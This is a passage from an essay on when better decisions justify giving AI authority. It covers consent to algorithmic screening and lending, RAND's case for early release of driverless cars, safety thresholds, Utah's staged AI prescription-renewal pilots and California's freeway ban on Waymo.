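Consent is most convincing as a justification when the patient really chooses the system. Patients validly agree to anaesthetics whose workings nobody fully understands, so Stone and Mittelstadt's worry that a patient can't be properly informed about something opaque seems too strict. For screening, a woman needs to know what the software will decide, how often this kind of screening misses cancers, and whether she can have two radiologists instead. If the hospital told the woman with the missed tumour none of this, it can't claim that she agreed to the arrangement, and would have to rely on the authority of the health service that approved it.

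A borrower's consent to automated assessment means little if every lender uses the same model. Suppose one lender still has its staff assess applicants but charges two percentage points more. On a loan of $15,000, the borrower would pay about $300 extra in the first year to avoid the model. That may be a reasonable alternative, but only for someone who can afford it.

The bank's position is also weaker when applicants can't go elsewhere. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that governments must have a rational basis for their decisions partly because people can't take their case to anyone else. The law gives private companies more freedom to decide badly. When ten lenders buy the same model, the van buyer has no more choice than he would with a government office, so there is a good case for holding the model's supplier to some of the standards that apply to governments.

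The pedestrian never agreed to share the road with AI drivers, but he never agreed to human drivers either, and requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable. If each of the town's million residents had a veto, a single objector could keep everyone else on roads that kill 100 people a year. Public approval has to substitute for his consent. He can at least vote for the people who give that approval, unless he is a child or a visitor, in which case he depends on others to look after his interests.

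### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how far better decisions justify giving AI authority. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view cite driverless cars, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less or not at all.

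Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. Rivals took the opposite position. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

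Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports him saying that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He opposed letting AI govern, but had a more mixed view of letting it complete a particular task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thought would often be desirable and save many lives. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his comparison with autocracy, which might decide faster but wouldn't be worth the loss of self-government. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous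 remarks.

Amodei's distinction is a good answer to anyone who uses the case for self-driving cars to argue for government by AI. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, and a town can withdraw a fleet's permission to operate. People disagree about how to share out a country's wealth, and if they handed that decision to a machine, they might be unable to take it back.

But the line between performing a task and governing is harder to draw than his examples suggest. A car that brakes for a child is performing a task, but the software running the whole fleet also determines how much danger cyclists bear for everyone else's benefit, which looks much more like public policy. A lending model performs a task for one bank, but if every bank uses it, its designers help decide who in the country can borrow.

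The town can limit the company to driving by setting the rules on shared risk itself and keeping the power to remove its cars. But that power will become harder to use each year as residents sell their own cars and their children never learn to drive.

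## Setting the threshold and the terms of release

The town will find it easiest to remove its driverless cars in the first few years, while residents still have cars of their own. So before the launch it should decide how much safer the fleet has to be and what would make the town stop it. People set very different thresholds. The MASAI screening trial allowed for up to 20% more interval cancers, while many people want a driverless car to be far safer than a human driver before they will ride in one.

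### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument for a low threshold is *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American research institute RAND. It uses a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves to compare two futures. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver, and by 2035 the cars are about 90% safer. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. By 2070 the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Early release saved more lives in the long run under all 500 sets of assumptions that Kalra and Groves tried.

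These forecasts are out of date. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and Waymo's taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, well past the 10% mark. But the argument still matters for companies with weaker records, and a smaller calculation shows how it works.

Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year for the next ten years. Once a company releases its driverless cars, they take over a tenth of all mileage in the first year, two tenths in the second, and so on. Then:

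lives saved in a year = 40,000 × share of mileage × reduction in risk

The company can release a car now that is 10% safer and upgrade it to 50% safer after five years. Or it can wait and release the 50% safer car in year six.

| | Lives saved, years 1–5 | Lives saved, years 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 6,000 | 80,000 | 86,000 |
| Wait five years | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Release now, permanent ban after two years | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |

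Early release saves 56,000 more lives than late release, but only 6,000 of those are saved because the first version is safer than human drivers. The other 50,000 are saved because adoption starts sooner. In year six, the car released early does 60% of the driving, compared with 10% for the car released late.

The argument therefore depends mainly on how fast people adopt the cars. If they adopted the late car twice as fast because it was so much safer, waiting would save 60,000 lives. If everybody switched in year six, waiting would save 100,000, more than releasing the cars early would. RAND does assume faster adoption for its late cars, but not fast enough to make up for a 20-year delay.

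RAND also assumes that the cars improve mostly by driving on public roads, so releasing them later delays the improvements. The calculation above makes waiting look better than RAND's model does, because it assumes the better car arrives in year six either way.

The head start matters so much in this calculation that early release would save lives overall even if the first version were *more* dangerous than human drivers. If it were 10% more dangerous, it would cause 6,000 extra deaths in the first five years, but early release would still save 74,000 lives overall. Releasing early would beat waiting even if the first version were 80% more dangerous. But few people would let a company knowingly cause thousands of deaths to get customers used to its product. Frick, who asks whether each act is justifiable at the time to the people it endangers, could object that everyone on the road in year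 one would be safer with human drivers. The government could also look for a less deadly way to speed up adoption, such as subsidising the better car when it arrives.

Kalra herself worried about a ban. She thought that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and that the right time for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. On the figures in the table, waiting is the better bet only if the chance of a permanent ban is above about 66%:

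86,000 − 84,800p = 30,000, which gives p ≈ 0.66

If people would adopt the late car twice as fast, that falls to about 31%. The ban also has to last, because if the government lifted it when the better car was ready, early release would save 31,200 lives, still slightly more than waiting. So far, the worst backlash has fallen on one company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash in October 2023, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis, but Waymo kept expanding.

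### When ordinary driving might become wrong

Bhargava and Berkey go much further than RAND in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They argue that it will be wrong for people to drive themselves on public roads once driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, are as good at getting people where they want to go, and put others at less risk.

Bhargava and Berkey start from drunk driving. A drunk driver exposes other people to a much higher risk when he could take a taxi home with little inconvenience. They think this is wrong because we must not choose a significantly riskier way of doing something when a safer way works as well and is at most modestly more burdensome. Under their four conditions, giving up manual driving would usually be less trouble than finding a taxi after a party. Some people love driving, but a love of drinking doesn't excuse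 drunk driving, and people could still drive on a racetrack. Bhargava and Berkey would eventually ban the sale of new ordinary cars, while letting people who can't afford a replacement keep driving their old ones.

They count even a 5% or 10% higher risk to others as significant, which seems too low a threshold. Suppose a careful driver is half as likely as the average driver to injure somebody. A driverless car that is 10% safer than average would be 80% more dangerous than she is, so making her use it would put other people at greater risk. The argument for making her switch is much stronger with a car as good as Waymo's. If its 82% reduction held wherever she drove, she would be nearly three times as dangerous as the car. But she can't buy a Waymo, and it doesn't go everywhere she does, so the other conditions do not hold yet.

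A town could therefore reasonably allow driverless cars long before it makes anyone use them.

### Reasons to ask for more than slightly better

One reason to set a higher bar is that the public wants one. In three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, the psychologists Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan found that people were reluctant to use driverless cars unless the cars were extremely safe. Participants distrusted algorithms, and many also believed that they drove better than average. Somebody who thinks she is half as likely to crash as the average driver has no reason to want a car that is only 10% safer than average.

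Many of these people must be overrating themselves, and a regulator needn't base its standard on their mistake. Anyone who distrusts the car can refuse to ride in it. But public opinion still affects how many lives the cars save, because fewer people will use cars they distrust, and an angry public is more likely to demand a ban.

Uncertain evidence is a good reason to require a large margin over human drivers. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 1.8 billion miles to have a good chance of showing that it causes fewer deaths. A fleet only 10% safer would need about 54 billion, or 200 times what Waymo has driven. About 160 million miles would be enough to show a reduction in injury crashes, which are much more common. A regulator that requires 10% fewer deaths therefore can't check before release whether a car meets the requirement. If it requires 50% fewer, a car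 that achieves only half its estimated improvement is still 25% safer than human drivers.

Some people also want a higher threshold because AI makes mistakes that no human would. Pedestrians know to watch for drivers looking at their phones, but they can't prepare for a car that confuses the moon with a traffic light, and every car running the same software may make the same mistake. These worries are reasonable, but requiring a better average does little to address them, since a car could be 90% safer overall and still drive off with someone trapped underneath. It makes more sense to require the car to pass tests for particular dangers, such as a person under it or a closed lane.

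### The German and British standards

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government concluded that licensing automated driving is justified only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a tougher benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer overall.

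Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in the town, but would kill only 60 if they were all careful and competent. A fleet that would kill 80 passes the German test and fails the British one. If the town follows the British standard, 20 more people die each year than if it allowed the fleet, because it holds the cars to a standard that its actual drivers don't meet.

The British standard does leave room for error, though, because a fleet that appears to match careful drivers can be a good deal worse than it looks and still be safer than the drivers it replaces. We can also apply the standard to a single manoeuvre by asking whether a careful driver would have done the same. But it is hard to measure a fleet against it, since nobody records how many miles careful people drive. The standard seems better for a new company with little evidence. It becomes hard to defend once the town is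 sure that the fleet would save those 20 people.

The German commission also had doubts about laws that would force people to use fully automated transport, so it probably would not have welcomed Bhargava and Berkey's ban.

### Staged release in Utah

A regulator can release a system to a few people, check every decision, and relax the checks as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with an AI system that renews prescriptions. Its maker, Doctronic, launched it in January 2026 under a state programme that temporarily waives some rules for AI companies. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about her condition, side effects and other drugs. The AI then either recommends a renewal or passes her to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, but the about 190 drugs it can renew include blood thinners and antidepressants,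 so a bad renewal could do serious harm.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed, sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the AI's renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a doctor checks each one afterwards.
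- After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Under the agreement, the first phase covers 250 patients, an average of little more than one for each of the 190 drugs. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* instead describes the phase as 250 renewals in each class of drug. That would be a much harder test, because an AI that is good at renewing allergy pills may not be good with blood thinners.

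The state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and that at least one doctor approved of 97% of the recommended renewals.

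For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720. The first doctor approved about 655 of those and questioned 65, and in about 22 cases neither doctor was satisfied. The AI passed the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, who thought about 87 of those referrals were needlessly cautious.

The 97% figure is biased upward because only the disputed cases were reviewed again. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 cases that the first one approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from what the AI had asked the patient. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

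On the other hand, 91% may be about as high as anyone could expect. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. None of these figures measures how often ordinary renewals go wrong, which is the comparison that matters. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so ordinary practice may not be very good.

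The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no score for reaching the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce does set pass marks for a second pilot, run by a company called Legion. Legion's AI must make decisions that doctors agree with on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's AI would fail that test with 91% agreement, or even 97%. But a doctor would fail too if doctors agree with each other only about 91% of the time. It might be better to set a limit on dangerous mistakes and count small differences of opinion separately.

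Even if the AI makes no dangerous mistakes with the first 250 patients, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, the rate could still be as high as about 0.25%. The monthly samples might not help much either. If the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in ten of them, doctors who check a random 5% would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The state will therefore also have to rely on complaints from patients and pharmacists, who can both ask for a doctor to review a renewal.

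### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state in an April 20 letter to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider whether the drug is still working and safe. Without that review, it said, patients could stay on the wrong drug for years.

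The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, refused. It pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five AI specialists who oversee the programme include no doctors. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had in effect been told "you don't have a say in it."

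The state was probably right not to suspend the pilot. A doctor was approving each renewal, so patients were at little extra risk, and stopping would have cut off the evidence that both sides needed. But the board's complaint about being left out is valid, and its medical objection will be stronger in phase two, when renewals go out before a doctor sees them. The state has since set up a working group with the board, removed one drug from the list, and tightened the rules on health records.

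The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described it as one of the state's pilots in October 2026. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and allows one extension of up to a year, so the pilot now needs that extension to continue. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

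Meanwhile the programme has grown. The health law scholar Michelle Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again. A whole programme can expand in a similar way. Doctronic's AI may not issue first prescriptions, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has now let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue them for acne creams and gels. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 500 patients, a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily after the AI issues them. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. Acne cream is a sensible place to start, but refills provide little evidence of whether an AI can choose a treatment. The legal scholar Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive only its own rules,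 so either company might still need federal permission.

A bank would need longer stages than Utah's, because defaults can take years to appear. If it moved to full automation after a 12-month pilot, it would do so before the most important results were in. It could keep sending a random share of applications to its staff to have something to compare the model with.

### Taking permission back

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 the week before, and another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones in May. The DMV restricted the company then, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000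 cars to fix the problem. When it happened again, the DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order covers only California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas that had freeway service, including Phoenix and Miami. It was the company's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Carscoops reported in November that Waymo had also issued two more safety recalls on a single day, one for a problem it could not yet fix.

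Waymo's good crash record did little to address the DMV's concern. The published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and even a low average crash rate would not have let a road worker predict whether the next car would stop at the cones. Like the town's cyclists, the workers face a new danger so that other people can travel. Because of the ban, some passengers will now take the freeway with a human driver, who may be more dangerous. But Waymo had already had one chance to fix the fault while its cars kept driving.

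Waymo's engineers can't tell by inspecting the network whether it has learned to recognise road closures in general or only the ones from May. So the DMV should ask to see the cars handle many new closures, with the cones and signs in unfamiliar arrangements.

The town could write similar terms into its permit. It might close a type of road to the fleet after a second incident of the same kind, and stop the fleet everywhere if injury crashes doubled. It should also say what evidence it would require before reopening the roads. The company would then know in advance what restrictions would follow a failure, and the council would have an alternative to banning the cars after a bad crash.
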